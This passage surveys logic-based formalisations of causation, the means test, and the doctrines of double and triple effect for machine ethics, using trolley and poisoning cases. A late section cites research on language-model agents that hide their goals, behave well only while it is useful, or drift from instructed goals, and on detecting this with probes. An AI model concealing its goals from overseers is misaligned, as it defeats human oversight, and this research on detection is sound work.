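Another approach follows the chain of events that did happen instead of asking what would have happened. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses a version of the event calculus, a logical notation for how events change facts over time. Under the first of its two main rules, a fact is a consequence of an event if the event occurs and has that fact as an effect, and the fact holds at the next moment. Under the second, an event is a consequence of a fact if the event requires that fact and occurs while it holds. The program links these steps into chains.

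In their version of the bottle example, Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. If Suzy throws and hits the bottle, she causes it to break, even though Billy was ready to throw. Likewise, the poison causes the man's death because the agent administers it, death is one of its effects, and the man is dead at the next moment.

But the rockfall may count as a cause too, because the rule does not require the fact to have been false before the event. If the rocks fall on the man after he has died, their effect is "dead", and he is dead at the next moment, so the rule is satisfied. We can avoid this by specifying that the rockfall occurs only if the man is alive, but then the verdict depends on how the modeller happened to write the event.

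The 2015 rules also link the steps without regard to time. Suppose a draught from an open door breaks a vase at noon. Someone closes the door, and a robot opens it again in the evening. Because the robot's action results in an open door, and the draught required an open door, the rules imply that the robot broke the vase hours before it acted. This problem cannot arise in the 2015 model, where the agent acts only once, at the beginning, but it matters for plans with several actions.

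*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) added times to the rules, so that an event can no longer cause something earlier. A smaller gap remains. If the robot opens the door in the morning, a resident closes it, a visitor opens it again and a draught then breaks the vase, the chain still includes the robot's action, because the rules don't check that the door stayed open in between.

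Sarmiento and colleagues close this gap with a definition based on Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The result might still have happened without that condition, since another sufficient set might have been available.

To apply the test to a sequence of events, they begin with the harm and work backwards. They pick a smallest set of facts that was enough to make the harm true. For each fact in that set, an event is a direct cause if it meets three conditions:

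- The event made the fact true.
- The fact was not already true just before the event.
- The fact stayed true until the harm.

If such an event was not an agent's action, the program looks for what triggered it and repeats the search. The search stops when it reaches an agent's action or the initial state.

The poison meets all three conditions because the man was alive before it, it killed him, and he stayed dead. The rockfall doesn't meet them all, because he was already dead when it happened. So the poison is the only cause of his death. If the do-no-harm test rejected every plan with an action that causes a final harm in this sense, it would reject the poisoning.

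The definition also gives sensible answers for the factories. If one starts earlier, it alone caused the village to lose its water, but if they start together, both caused the loss. Sarmiento and colleagues implemented the definition in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program's solutions are sets of facts that fit its rules. They proved that the program finds exactly the causes that the definition implies, provided the formula for the result is in a standard form without redundant parts. Their language has no conditional effects, so a modeller would have to split the tram's "advance" event into a separate event for each track.

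The result still depends on which facts we use to describe the situation. In another of their examples, a man receives an electric shock through a circuit with several switches in parallel. One agent closes a switch. Later, a second agent closes another switch at the same moment as a third turns on the power. One closed switch would have been enough, but all three agents count as causes because each made a new fact true. The rockfall would also count as a cause if we described the man as "poisoned" and "crushed" and defined the harm as either of these. The poison counts as a cause either way, but under this description an agent who drops a rock on a corpse also counts as a killer.

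### Where tracing and but-for reasoning go wrong

Tracing can miss harm that comes from preventing a rescue. Suppose a robot locks the front door just before a nurse arrives to give a resident his insulin, and he dies at the next step because nobody treated him. The do-no-harm test rejects the plan, because without the lock the nurse would have come in and he would have lived. But if we trace his death backwards, we find only that he was untreated, which had been true from the start, so the search ends in the initial state without reaching the lock. Sarmiento and colleagues leave prevention for future work.

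Berreby and colleagues handle prevention with a separate rule. One event prevents another if it removes a fact the second event needed, everything else the second event needed was in place, and the second event did not occur. Locking the door prevents the treatment under this rule. The rule gives the right result without replaying the whole plan, but it again requires asking what would have happened, since the nurse's visit never took place.

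Tracing can also count an action as a cause of harm that would have happened anyway. If both tracks in the switch case lead to the same man, the tram will kill him at the same moment whatever the bystander does. She pulls the lever, and the tram takes the left-hand track and kills him. The chain runs from her pull to his death, so the pull is a cause on the NESS definition. It is also a cause on Halpern and Pearl's approach if we hold fixed that the tram was not on the right-hand track. The do-no-harm test in its original form permits the pull because he also dies in the replay.

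The but-for verdict seems better here, even though the case resembles the poisoning in that the man dies with or without the agent's action. But-for reasoning permits both actions and a ban on every cause of harm forbids both, so neither definition of cause distinguishes the two cases. Most of us would want to condemn the poisoner and not the bystander, because the poisoner creates a new threat and shortens the man's life, while the bystander only changes the route by which an existing threat reaches the man.

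Sarmiento and colleagues would probably reply that we are asking too much of a definition of cause. In Wright's account of legal liability, a court asks first whether the conduct was of a kind that can make someone liable, then whether it contributed to the injury, and finally whether other causes reduce or cancel the liability. Wright considers only the second question purely factual. A planner that rejected every plan with an action that causes harm in the NESS sense would skip the third, and it would forbid the bystander to pull the lever even though the man dies on either track.

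## Testing whether harm is a means, and applying double effect

Pulling the lever and pushing the man off the footbridge both fail the do-no-harm test, because leaving out either action would avoid a death. Double effect distinguishes the two plans by whether the agent needs that death to achieve the goal. Lindner and colleagues check this with a second replay test.

### The means test

The test takes a plan that reaches its goal and checks a harmful fact in the final state against a fact in the goal:

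1. Find the actions in the plan that have the harmful fact as an effect.
2. Choose some of these actions and delete that effect from them, keeping their other effects.
3. Replay the plan from the initial state under the skipping rule, and see whether the goal fact still holds at the end.
4. Do this for every possible choice of actions. If the goal fact ever fails, the harmful fact is a means to it.

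A fact m is a means to a goal fact g if g is in s(π) but not in s(π′) for some set B of actions in π, where π′ is π with the effect m deleted from every action in B. A plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle if no fact in s(π) with negative utility is a means to any goal fact.

The footbridge plan fails this test because the five men die if we delete "man := dead on track" from the effects of "push". In the switch task, Lindner and colleagues reason that the five would survive even if the man's death were not an effect of the plan's actions, so the plan passes. But his death is actually an effect of the tram's event "advance", and "pull" only moves the lever, so the test has nothing to delete.

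### Why the test needs every combination

Suppose a robot switches on an electric light and lights a candle, so that an object in a dark room becomes visible. Both actions have the effect "room = illuminated". If we delete this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room. The object stops being visible only when we delete the effect from both actions, so a test that deleted one effect at a time would give the wrong result that the light in the room was not a means to seeing the object.

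Deleting the fact everywhere at once would work for the lamp and the candle, but Lindner and colleagues use a toggle switch to show that it can fail. Pressing the switch makes "pressed" true. An event then flips the light and makes "pressed" false again. If the plan presses the switch twice, the light flips twice and ends up as it started. Deleting both presses gives the same result, because the light never flips. Deleting only one leaves the light in the opposite state, so the test has to try partial deletions too.

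The toggle switch also shows that "means" has a slightly unusual sense here. Suppose the light is on at the start, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the robot's plan is to press the switch twice. The robot could achieve the goal by leaving the switch alone, but pressing it still counts as a means under the test, because this plan would fail if one of the presses had no effect.

### A plan that fails only the narrower principle

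A plan can satisfy the do-no-harm principle and still violate the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, even though the latter tolerates harmful side effects. Lindner and colleagues show this with an example that has three facts, p, h and g, which are all false at the start. The harm is h and the goal is g. The plan has one action, which makes p and h true. An event then makes g true if p and h are both true or both false, and it always makes h true.

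| Run | Before the event | Goal g at the end | Harm h at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan as written | p and h true | true | true |
| Without the action | p and h false | true | true |
| The action without its effect h | p true, h false | false | true |

The harm occurs even without the action, so the plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle. But if we keep the action and delete the harm from its effects, p and h no longer match and the goal fails. The harm is therefore a means, and the plan violates the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.

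This example is artificial, but something similar happens with the man whom an agent poisons just before a rockfall would have killed him. Suppose the poisoner wants a legacy, which an event pays out at time 1 only if the man is already dead. The plan still passes the do-no-harm test. But if we delete "man := dead" from the poisoning, he is alive at time 1 and the poisoner gets nothing. His death is therefore a means, and the plan fails the do-no-instrumental-harm test. It fails only because the poisoner profits from the death. An agent who poisoned the man through carelessness, while pursuing some other goal, would pass both tests.

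### The five conditions of double effect

Lindner and colleagues call a plan permissible under the double-effect principle if it meets all five conditions below. The table applies them to the switch and footbridge cases.

| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| No action has a negative utility | Passes: "pull" is worth 0 | Fails: "push" is worth −1 |
| At least one goal fact has a positive utility | Passes: "men = alive" is worth 5 | Passes: "men = alive" is worth 5 |
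| No goal fact has a negative utility | Passes | Passes |
| No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Passes | Fails: the man's death is a means |
| The utilities in the final state add up to more than 0 | Passes: 5 − 1 = 4 | Passes: 5 − 1 = 4 |

The principle of double effect permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man. A program can report both reasons for forbidding the push: the action is bad in itself, and the plan uses the man's death as a means. The second reason would still apply if the modeller classed pushing as neutral.

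The first three conditions can be checked using only the plan, the goal and the list of utilities, but they rule out some plans that few people would object to. If a robot's goal is to move a chair, and the chair's position has a utility of 0, the plan fails the second condition even though it harms nobody. The traditional doctrine does not rule out such plans, because it applies to acts with both a good and a bad effect. We could apply the principle only to plans that cause some harm, but we would first need a sound test of what a plan causes.

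Doing nothing violates the last condition because its total is −4, so the bystander on the footbridge has no permissible option. The tradition, however, would permit her to do nothing.

### Good facts that the plan did not bring about

The fifth condition is supposed to ensure that the good outweighs the harm, but it adds up everything in the final state, including facts the plan didn't affect. Suppose we swap the people in the switch task, so that the one man is on the right-hand track and the five are on the left. The bystander's goal is to save the one man. If she pulls the lever, he lives and the five die, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4, so the plan fails, as it should.

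Adding the fact "hospital = open", with a utility of 10, raises the total to 1 − 5 + 10 = 6, even though the hospital is in another town and stays open whatever she does. The plan also meets the other four conditions: pulling the lever is neutral, the man's survival is a good goal, no goal fact is bad, and the deaths of the five do not help save him. The double-effect principle therefore permits her to pull the lever, which saves one person and kills five, although doing nothing would have given a higher total of −1 + 5 + 10 = 14.

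Bad facts elsewhere can distort the verdict in the other direction. If a distant famine has a utility of −10, pulling the lever in the original switch task gives a total utility of 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so the principle forbids saving the five.

One way to fix this is to subtract the total for doing nothing. The hospital and the famine then cancel out, leaving 6 − 14 = −8 for the pull that kills five and 4 − (−4) = 8 for the pull that saves them. The HERA library for single decisions counts only the consequences that the action caused. The hospital would have been open anyway, so HERA leaves it out and the total is 1 − 5 = −4. But for the same reason, it also leaves out the death of the person thrown off the overloaded boat.

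### The looping track

In Thomson's loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the man on it can stop the trolley. His being hit is a means to saving them, so double effect seems to forbid turning the trolley. We can write the case as a planning task by adapting the switch task:

- Initial state: man = alive, men = alive, tram = start, lever = right.
- Goal: men = alive.
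- Action "pull": lever := left.
- Event "advance", at time 1: the tram moves onto the right-hand track or the loop, depending on the lever.
- Event "collide", at time 2: a tram on the right-hand track kills the five men, and a tram on the loop kills the one man.
- Event "return", at time 3: if the tram is on the loop and the man is still alive, the five men die.

The utilities are the same as in the switch task. If the bystander pulls the lever, the tram enters the loop and kills the man, and the five survive because "return" has no effect. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

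No action has "man := dead" as an effect, because "pull" only moves the lever. There is nothing to delete, so the man's death does not count as a means. The plan meets all five conditions, and the double-effect principle permits it. Yet if we deleted his death from the event "collide", he would be alive at time 3 and the five would die.

The verdict matches Thomson's view that turning the trolley is permissible, but the test does not reach it for any reason she would recognise. It gives the same verdict whenever the agent sets something in motion and an event does the killing, which includes the footbridge case if we describe it in slightly more detail. Suppose "push" has the effect "man := on track". At time 1 the tram kills the man if he is on the track, and at time 2 it kills the five unless he is dead. His death is no longer an effect of the push, so the plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm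 principle. If the modeller also gives "push" a utility of 0, the plan satisfies the double-effect principle too. The original footbridge task gets the expected verdict only because it treats the fall and the death as a single effect of the push.

An obvious repair is to delete the harm from events as well as actions. In the original switch task, the five still survive after this deletion, so the man's death still counts as a side effect. In the loop task and the more detailed footbridge task, the five die, so his death counts as a means.

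However, this repair forbids too much on its own. Suppose a cyclist dies in an accident, and a surgical robot that had nothing to do with the accident transplants his kidney into a patient who needs it. If we delete his death, there is no kidney to transplant and the goal fails. The repaired test would therefore forbid organ donation after accidents, which the original test permits. We can fix this by forbidding a harm only if it is a means and the plan also caused it, using the NESS definition of cause. A but-for definition would once again excuse the man who poisons for a legacy. Under the NESS definition, the poisoner caused the death and the surgical robot did not, so the combined test handles all of these cases.

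These results concern the 2019 definitions. *Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2020 journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. Its abstract describes the same aims and mentions no change to the means test.

### HERA and the lying robot

HERA's definition of double effect also has five conditions, but it applies to a single action in a causal agency model. Lindner and colleagues require that:

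1. the action is good or neutral;
2. the agent intends no bad consequence;
3. the agent intends at least one good consequence;
4. no bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one;
5. the consequences that the action caused have a positive total.

The robot that lies to get Mr Smith to exercise illustrates the fourth condition. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his good health has a utility of 5, for a total of 4. The robot intends only his health. If lying itself has a utility of 0, the action meets every condition except the fourth. Mr Smith would not become healthy without the false belief, so the bad consequence causes the good one and HERA forbids the lie.

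If the modeller assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead, the belief is neutral and the fourth condition no longer applies, but the lie violates the first condition. HERA forbids the lie with either assignment, although utilitarianism permits it. The robot would explain the verdict differently in each case.

HERA can override any consequence in the chain, so it does not matter whether the agent or the trolley does the killing. For the loop case, let a₁ be turning the trolley, c₁ the death of the one man and c₂ the death of the five. The equations are c₁ := a₁ and c₂ := not a₁ or not c₁. If the bystander turns the trolley but we force c₁ to be false, the five die. The man's death therefore causes their survival, and HERA forbids turning the trolley.

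The loop and switch verdicts require a broader reading of the definition. As printed, it counts only what an action makes true as a consequence. In the standard case, throwing the switch makes it true that one person dies and false that five others die. Only the one death would count, so the total would be −1 and HERA would forbid the action. Lindner and colleagues permit it, so they must also be counting the deaths it prevents.

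HERA's fourth condition is also broader than the one for plans. It rules out any action in which a bad consequence causes a good one, whether or not the agent cares about the good one. Suppose the man on the side track in the standard switch case is a registered organ donor, and his death saves a stranger. HERA's condition then rules out throwing the switch. The condition for plans covers only goal facts, so it still permits it. This seems more sensible, since an unexpected benefit to a stranger does not turn a side effect into part of the agent's plan.

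However, the test for plans has a gap that the lying robot could exploit. If the robot tells the lie, waits until Mr Smith is healthy and then confesses, the final state contains no false belief. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle applies only to harms in the final state, so it does not cover the false belief, even though that belief was a means.

The usual remedy for temporary harms does not work here. We could add a permanent marker, "Mr Smith was deceived", with a utility of −1. The marker remains at the end, but deleting it does not affect his motivation, which depends on the belief. The test therefore classifies the marker as a side effect, and the plan passes all five conditions with a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4. To close this gap, the program would have to run the means test on every harm the plan causes at any point, including those it later undoes.

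### Double effect in the event calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a richer language called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, and for what it ought to do. A program then tries to prove each part of the doctrine from a set of statements about the world. They break the doctrine down as follows:

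- **C1. The action is not forbidden.** The program must fail to prove that the agent ought not to perform it.
- **C2. The net benefit exceeds a threshold γ.** For each moment up to a time limit, the program adds the values of the facts that the action brings about and subtracts the values of the facts that it ends.
- **C3. The agent intends good effects and no bad ones.** The program must prove that the agent intends at least one good effect, and fail to prove that it intends any bad one. The net benefit must still exceed γ if we ignore all the other good effects.
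- **C4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.** The program must prove this for every pair of a bad and a good effect.
- **C5. The agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act.** Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave this for future work because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

C2 avoids the problem of the distant hospital, because the action neither opens nor closes the hospital. C3 is stricter than the condition for plans, since a benefit the agent did not intend cannot justify a harmful action. But C1 and the second half of C3 require only that something cannot be proved, so the agent passes them if the statements do not mention a bad intention.

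Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their definition on a switch case and a footbridge case with two people in danger instead of five. They gave each death a value of −1 and everything else 0, and set the threshold γ to 0.5. With these numbers, the printed formula for C2 would forbid throwing the switch. The action brings about one death and ends none, since the two people in danger are not dead yet, so its net benefit is negative. But they also simulated each case with and without the action. Compared with doing nothing, throwing the switch leads to one fewer death, and this benefit of 1 is above the threshold. The formula would need to make this comparison explicitly.

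In their results, throwing the switch meets C1 to C4, while pushing the man fails only C4. For C4, the program tests whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer follows, the first was a means to it. (The printed formula deletes the statements it should keep, but the explanation in words is clear.) The trolley still turns away from the two people when the man on the side track is removed, but nothing stops it when the man on the bridge is removed.

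This test resembles Thomson's question about what would happen if the one person vanished. It also works for the loop case, because without the man the trolley would come round and hit the five. But removing a person also removes everything he does that is unrelated to the harm, so the test can't distinguish needing the person from needing him to be hurt. Suppose a robot asks a nurse to take medicine to a patient, and she sprains her ankle on the way but still delivers it. Her injury did not help the patient, but if we remove the nurse, the medicine never arrives, so the test counts her injury as a means.

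The problem is worse when the harm and the benefit affect the same person. For example, a cancer patient loses his hair during treatment and recovers. The hair loss is clearly a side effect, but if we delete every statement about the patient, we can no longer prove that he recovers, so the test wrongly counts the hair loss as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition a first cut and admit that it becomes unintuitive when two effects have an object in common.

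They also sketch a simpler rule for STRIPS, a classic planning format in which each action has preconditions and adds or deletes facts. Under this rule, one fact is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds the other fact. Lindner and colleagues object that this ignores that different actions may contribute to different parts of a goal. If the household robot switches off the power, replaces the light fitting and then posts a letter, the rule counts the power cut as a means to posting the letter.

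The rule can also miss an obvious means. Suppose a robot kills a guard and then takes his key, which it can do only if he is dead. Having the key is the goal. The guard's death is a precondition of the same action that achieves the goal, and no later action adds it. Under a literal reading of the rule, his death was not a means.

### Means in logic programs

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya test whether a harm is a means by asking a single counterfactual question: would the goal have failed if the harm had not happened? Their method has three steps, based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The program first finds the actions that explain the harm and the goal. It then overrides the rules that produce the harm, so that the harm is false. Finally, it checks whether the goal still follows.

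They apply this to the two bomber pilots. Under the rules for the terror bomber, bombing a civilian target kills civilians, their deaths terrorise the enemy, and terrorising the enemy ends the war. The war does not end unless the civilians die, so their deaths are a means. For the tactical bomber, the bombing destroys a military target, which ends the war, and separately kills civilians. The war ends whether or not the civilians die, so their deaths are a side effect.

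In another example, two allied countries each kill civilians, and either country's killings would be enough to terrorise the enemy, so removing only one leaves the result unchanged, as with the lamp and the candle. Pereira and Saptawijaya get the right answer by asking what would have happened if neither country had killed anyone. But they had to choose this question themselves, whereas the test for plans tries every combination.

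Overriding the rules that lead to a harm blocks it, whoever or whatever causes it. In the loop case, the program includes a rule that the five survive if the trolley hits the man. If the trolley does not hit him, the goal of saving the five fails. Hitting him is therefore a means to that goal, so double effect forbids turning the trolley.

Berreby and colleagues had criticised earlier programs by Pereira and Saptawijaya because the programmer built in the answer by labelling each killing as intentional or unintentional. The programs then ruled out those labelled intentional. In the counterfactual version, the modeller supplies only causal rules, and the program derives from them which harms are means.

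Berreby and colleagues look for chains of events instead of using counterfactuals of this kind. Their program forbids an action if it causes a bad event that causes a good event or prevents another bad one. It also forbids an action if it prevents a good event and this causes another good event or prevents a bad one. On the footbridge, the tram's collision with the man prevents its collision with the five, so the program forbids the push. At the switch, pulling the lever prevents the collision with the five and the man's death plays no part in preventing it, so these rules don't forbid pulling the lever.

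They treat intending an event as the same thing as using it as a means, so a single set of rules covers both conditions. To check whether the good outweighs the bad, they compare events in pairs and count an action as impermissible if a bad event affects more people than a good one. This gives the wrong answer when there are several events of the same kind. For example, pulling a lever might prevent one crash that would kill five people but cause three crashes that kill four people each. The rule permits this, even though twelve people die to save five, because no single crash the action causes is worse than the one it prevents.

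### Triple effect

Most of these programs forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, which is a problem for anyone who accepts double effect but agrees with Thomson that turning it is permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with this problem. As Pereira and Saptawijaya explain, she distinguishes between doing something *in order that* an effect will occur and doing it *because* the effect will occur. Double effect doesn't treat actions of the second kind separately. Triple effect permits them even when the effect is a harm that the agent needs.

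A teacher gives a test to find out what her pupils know. It takes up a whole lesson, which she would normally consider too much time, but she expects the test to make them study at home. She gives it because they will study, and would not give it otherwise, but her purpose is still to find out what they know.

A defender of triple effect can describe the loop case in the same way. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five head-on. She would not turn it if it were then going to hit them from the other side, so she turns it because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. The bystander on the footbridge has no such defence, because she pushes the man so that the trolley will hit him.

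Pereira and Saptawijaya model this by asking whether the agent did anything to put the man on the track. In the loop case he was already there, so their program permits turning the trolley. In a variant, the side track is empty and the agent both turns the trolley and pushes a man in front of it. Without the push, the trolley would not have hit him, so the program forbids this plan under both doctrines.

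This gives the expected answers for both cases, but it replaces Kamm's distinction, which is about the agent's reasons, with one that depends only on how the man got there. If the bystander hates the man on the loop and turns the trolley in order to kill him, the program still classifies this as permissible.

It would also have trouble with Thomson's surgeon, who cuts up a healthy patient to save five others. Suppose the patient came to the hospital on his own for a check-up. The rules are then that the five survive if they get his organs, and that they get his organs if the surgeon operates while he is there. These rules have exactly the same form as those for the loop case. The surgeon did nothing to put the patient there, so a program that permits turning the trolley must also permit the operation, even though the surgeon clearly cuts him open to take his organs.

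Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect, but it does so only in the sense that it is stricter. C4 forbids using any bad effect as a means, which triple effect sometimes allows, so their program would not permit turning the trolley in the loop case. Dropping C4 and relying on C3, which forbids intending a bad effect, would make the program permit pushing the man off the bridge, because C4 was the only condition that the push failed in their simulations. The push passes C3 because the program infers the agent's intention from the agent's obligation to save the two people on the track, and nothing in the program's statements implies that the agent also intends to hit the man.

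## Deciding what the agent intends and what counts as the harm

Double effect forbids an agent to intend a harm, whether as a goal or as a means, so a program that applies it has to identify what the agent intends. This seems easy for a planner, which is given an explicit goal before it begins to search. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat that goal as the agent's intention, and the means test then finds the facts that the plan relies on to reach it.

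Models of a single decision have no such goal. In HERA, the modeller lists the intentions behind each action by hand, and HERA's Kantian test needs a similar list of goals. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, found that users had difficulty writing these lists. Their agent Juno, which is built around HERA, needs only the goals of the system as a whole. It treats a system goal as the goal of an action if the action is a but-for cause of that goal being achieved. Under this rule, an action has no goal if its result would have come about anyway, even if the system acted to bring about that result.

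### Why a utility function is not enough

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that we can't read an agent's intentions from a utility function. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same available actions and the same utility function. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. But the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. In their view, only the first car complies with double effect.

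The cars can share a utility function, even though only one of them likes killing dogs, if the function measures how good the outcomes are rather than what each car wants. A function based on the second car's actual choices would presumably reflect its liking for dead dogs.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of winning a million dollars. This has a high utility for most people, but few intend to do it because they know it is out of reach. They conclude that an intention depends on at least the utility of a result and the perceived chance of achieving it. They leave open how motivations turn into intentions.

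An agent's explicit goal can also leave out some of its preferences. Suppose a car has to reach the station by one of two equally short roads, and a dog is lying on one of them. If the car's planner breaks ties in favour of hitting dogs, it will choose that road. But the dog is not part of the goal, and the car would still reach the station if we deleted the dog's death, so the means test classifies the death as a side effect. We could detect the preference only by examining how the planner chooses between plans.

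Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's gray-box requirement sets the minimum access a checker needs, which is to be able to establish at any moment what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. They consider it impossible to verify a black box, where the checker can see only inputs and actions. Such a system could describe its intentions in words, but the checker would have to trust that the description was honest.

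A planner with an explicit goal meets the requirement once someone has also classified its actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that tries to maximise its total reward with incomplete information about its situation. It doesn't meet the requirement because it has no separate goal, and each state is an indivisible whole, so a checker can't pick out the good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing the states with variables and adding goal states for the agent to reach while it collects reward.

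### Deriving intentions from utilities and beliefs

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) derive an agent's intentions from its utilities and beliefs, representing the beliefs as probabilities over causal models. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Their idea is that an agent acts in order to affect something if it would have no reason to act once that thing was settled.

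To find out what an agent intends to affect by doing a, we choose a reference set of alternative actions and look for a set of variables O that meets two conditions:

- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the values it would have under a), for the best alternative a′ in the reference set.
- No smaller part of O meets the first condition.

EU stands for expected utility. The agent intends to affect every variable in such a set.

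Suppose the bystander at the switch assigns −1 to each death and −0.1 to the effort of pulling the lever. Pulling is worth −1.1 to her and doing nothing is worth −5. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, so she would have no reason to pull. She therefore intends to affect whether the five live. If instead the one man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6 and she would still prefer to pull, so she does not intend his death. Fixing both outcomes, his death and the survival of the five, would also remove her reason to pull, but this larger set of outcomes fails the second condition.

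The definition uses sets of variables because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither.

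The choice of reference set can change what we conclude an agent intends. A philanthropist, Daniel, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics or one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values schools and clinics equally and chooses the first. If we compare his choice with every alternative, he intends to support only the schools, because he would switch to the second programme if the five schools were guaranteed. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer. They often take the default action as the reference set, sometimes adding whatever society regards as the moral choice.

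Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need a further definition for intending a particular outcome. If a patient dies during a risky cancer operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether he lived, but she did not intend his death. So they count an outcome as intended only if the agent considers it possible and no other possible value of the same variable has a higher expected utility. This gives the right answer for the surgeon, but it also implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize. They admit that "hopes" would be a better word than "intends" here, so the lottery example is still a problem for their definition.

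*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) replaces Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition with one based on the specific outcomes that gave the agent its reason for choosing a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Roughly, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed in the circumstances where the chosen policy produces it. In the paper's running example, an algorithm does best when the user falls asleep, which it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep. Ward and colleagues think the definition has this backwards, since an outcome that the algorithm can't influence gives it no reason to choose one policy over another.

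### Systems that have learned their goals

These definitions help only if we know the agent's utilities and beliefs, which nobody writes down for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. With a language model we are uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The model's own statements aren't reliable evidence of either, because it may assert one thing and later contradict it. The paper suggests studying models that act, such as coding agents, because their actions can conflict with what they say.

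An agent's actions can also mislead us about what it intends. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines tests of behaviour in altered environments with probes, which try to read information from a model's internal representations.

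The experiments in *Technical Report* (2025) suggest that a language model agent may not keep the goal in its instructions, so that goal is a less reliable guide to what the agent intends than a planner's explicit goal. Some of the agents managed investment portfolios, where making a profit could compete with reducing emissions. The experimenters had agents spend a period on an instrumental goal and later asked them what their goal was. The longer this period lasted, the more the agents' answers departed from the original goal. Their answers changed as their behaviour drifted, so asking them was informative, but it would be less so with an agent that had a reason to hide its goal.

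We can still apply the means test to a language model's plan by using the goal the user gave the model. This would show whether the plan uses a harm to achieve what the user wanted, but not whether the model had some other goal that the harm served.

### The body on the track

Even if we know the agent's goal exactly, we still have to decide which facts count as the harm. The bystander on the footbridge could claim that she never intended the man's death, because she only needed his body on the track and would have been delighted if he had got up unhurt.

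Some harms are so close to what the agent needs that calling them side effects seems evasive, but "close" is hard to define. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two operations on a pregnant woman. Someone who thinks it wrong for a doctor to perform an abortion to save her life might still allow the doctor to remove her womb if she has cancer. Yet we could argue that the fetus's death is a side effect in both operations, or part of the means in both. According to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

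The footbridge task of Lindner and colleagues avoids the problem by treating the man's death and his position as a single fact, "man = dead on track". We can separate them as follows:

- Initial state: position = bridge, man = alive, men = alive.
- Goal: men = alive.
- Action "push": precondition position = bridge, effect position := track.
- Event "advance", at time 1: if position = track, then man := dead; if position = bridge, then men := dead.
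- Moral utility: as before for the lives and for pushing, and 0 for either position.

Because the tram now does the killing, we need the stricter version of the means test, which deletes harms from events as well.

| Run | Position | One man | Five men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan as written | track | dead | alive |
| The man's death deleted | track | alive | alive |
| "position := track" deleted | bridge | alive | dead |

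The five would survive even if the man did not die, so his death is a side effect. His position is a means, but it has a utility of 0 and does not count as a harm. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle therefore permits the push. The double-effect principle still forbids it, but only because the modeller gave "push" a utility of −1. If we change this to 0, the plan meets all five conditions.

This version is hard to reject as a bad description of the case. The stricter test handled the more detailed version correctly, but in that version the tram killed the five unless the man was dead. A heavy body stops a tram whether it is alive or dead, so the new version is more accurate, although its verdict is harder to accept.

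Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get a similar result for the loop case. If one variable represents the trolley hitting the man and another represents his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable represents both, she intends to kill him. They suggest using the single variable for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they call intention "very much model dependent".

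If we turned their suggestion into a rule that merges two facts whenever the agent is certain that one will lead to the other, the rule would forbid the push, because being on the track is certain to kill the man. But the tactical bomber may be just as certain that destroying his target will kill the civilians nearby. The rule would then merge the target's destruction with the civilians' deaths and count those deaths as a means. It would condemn both bombers, and double effect would no longer distinguish between them as it is supposed to.

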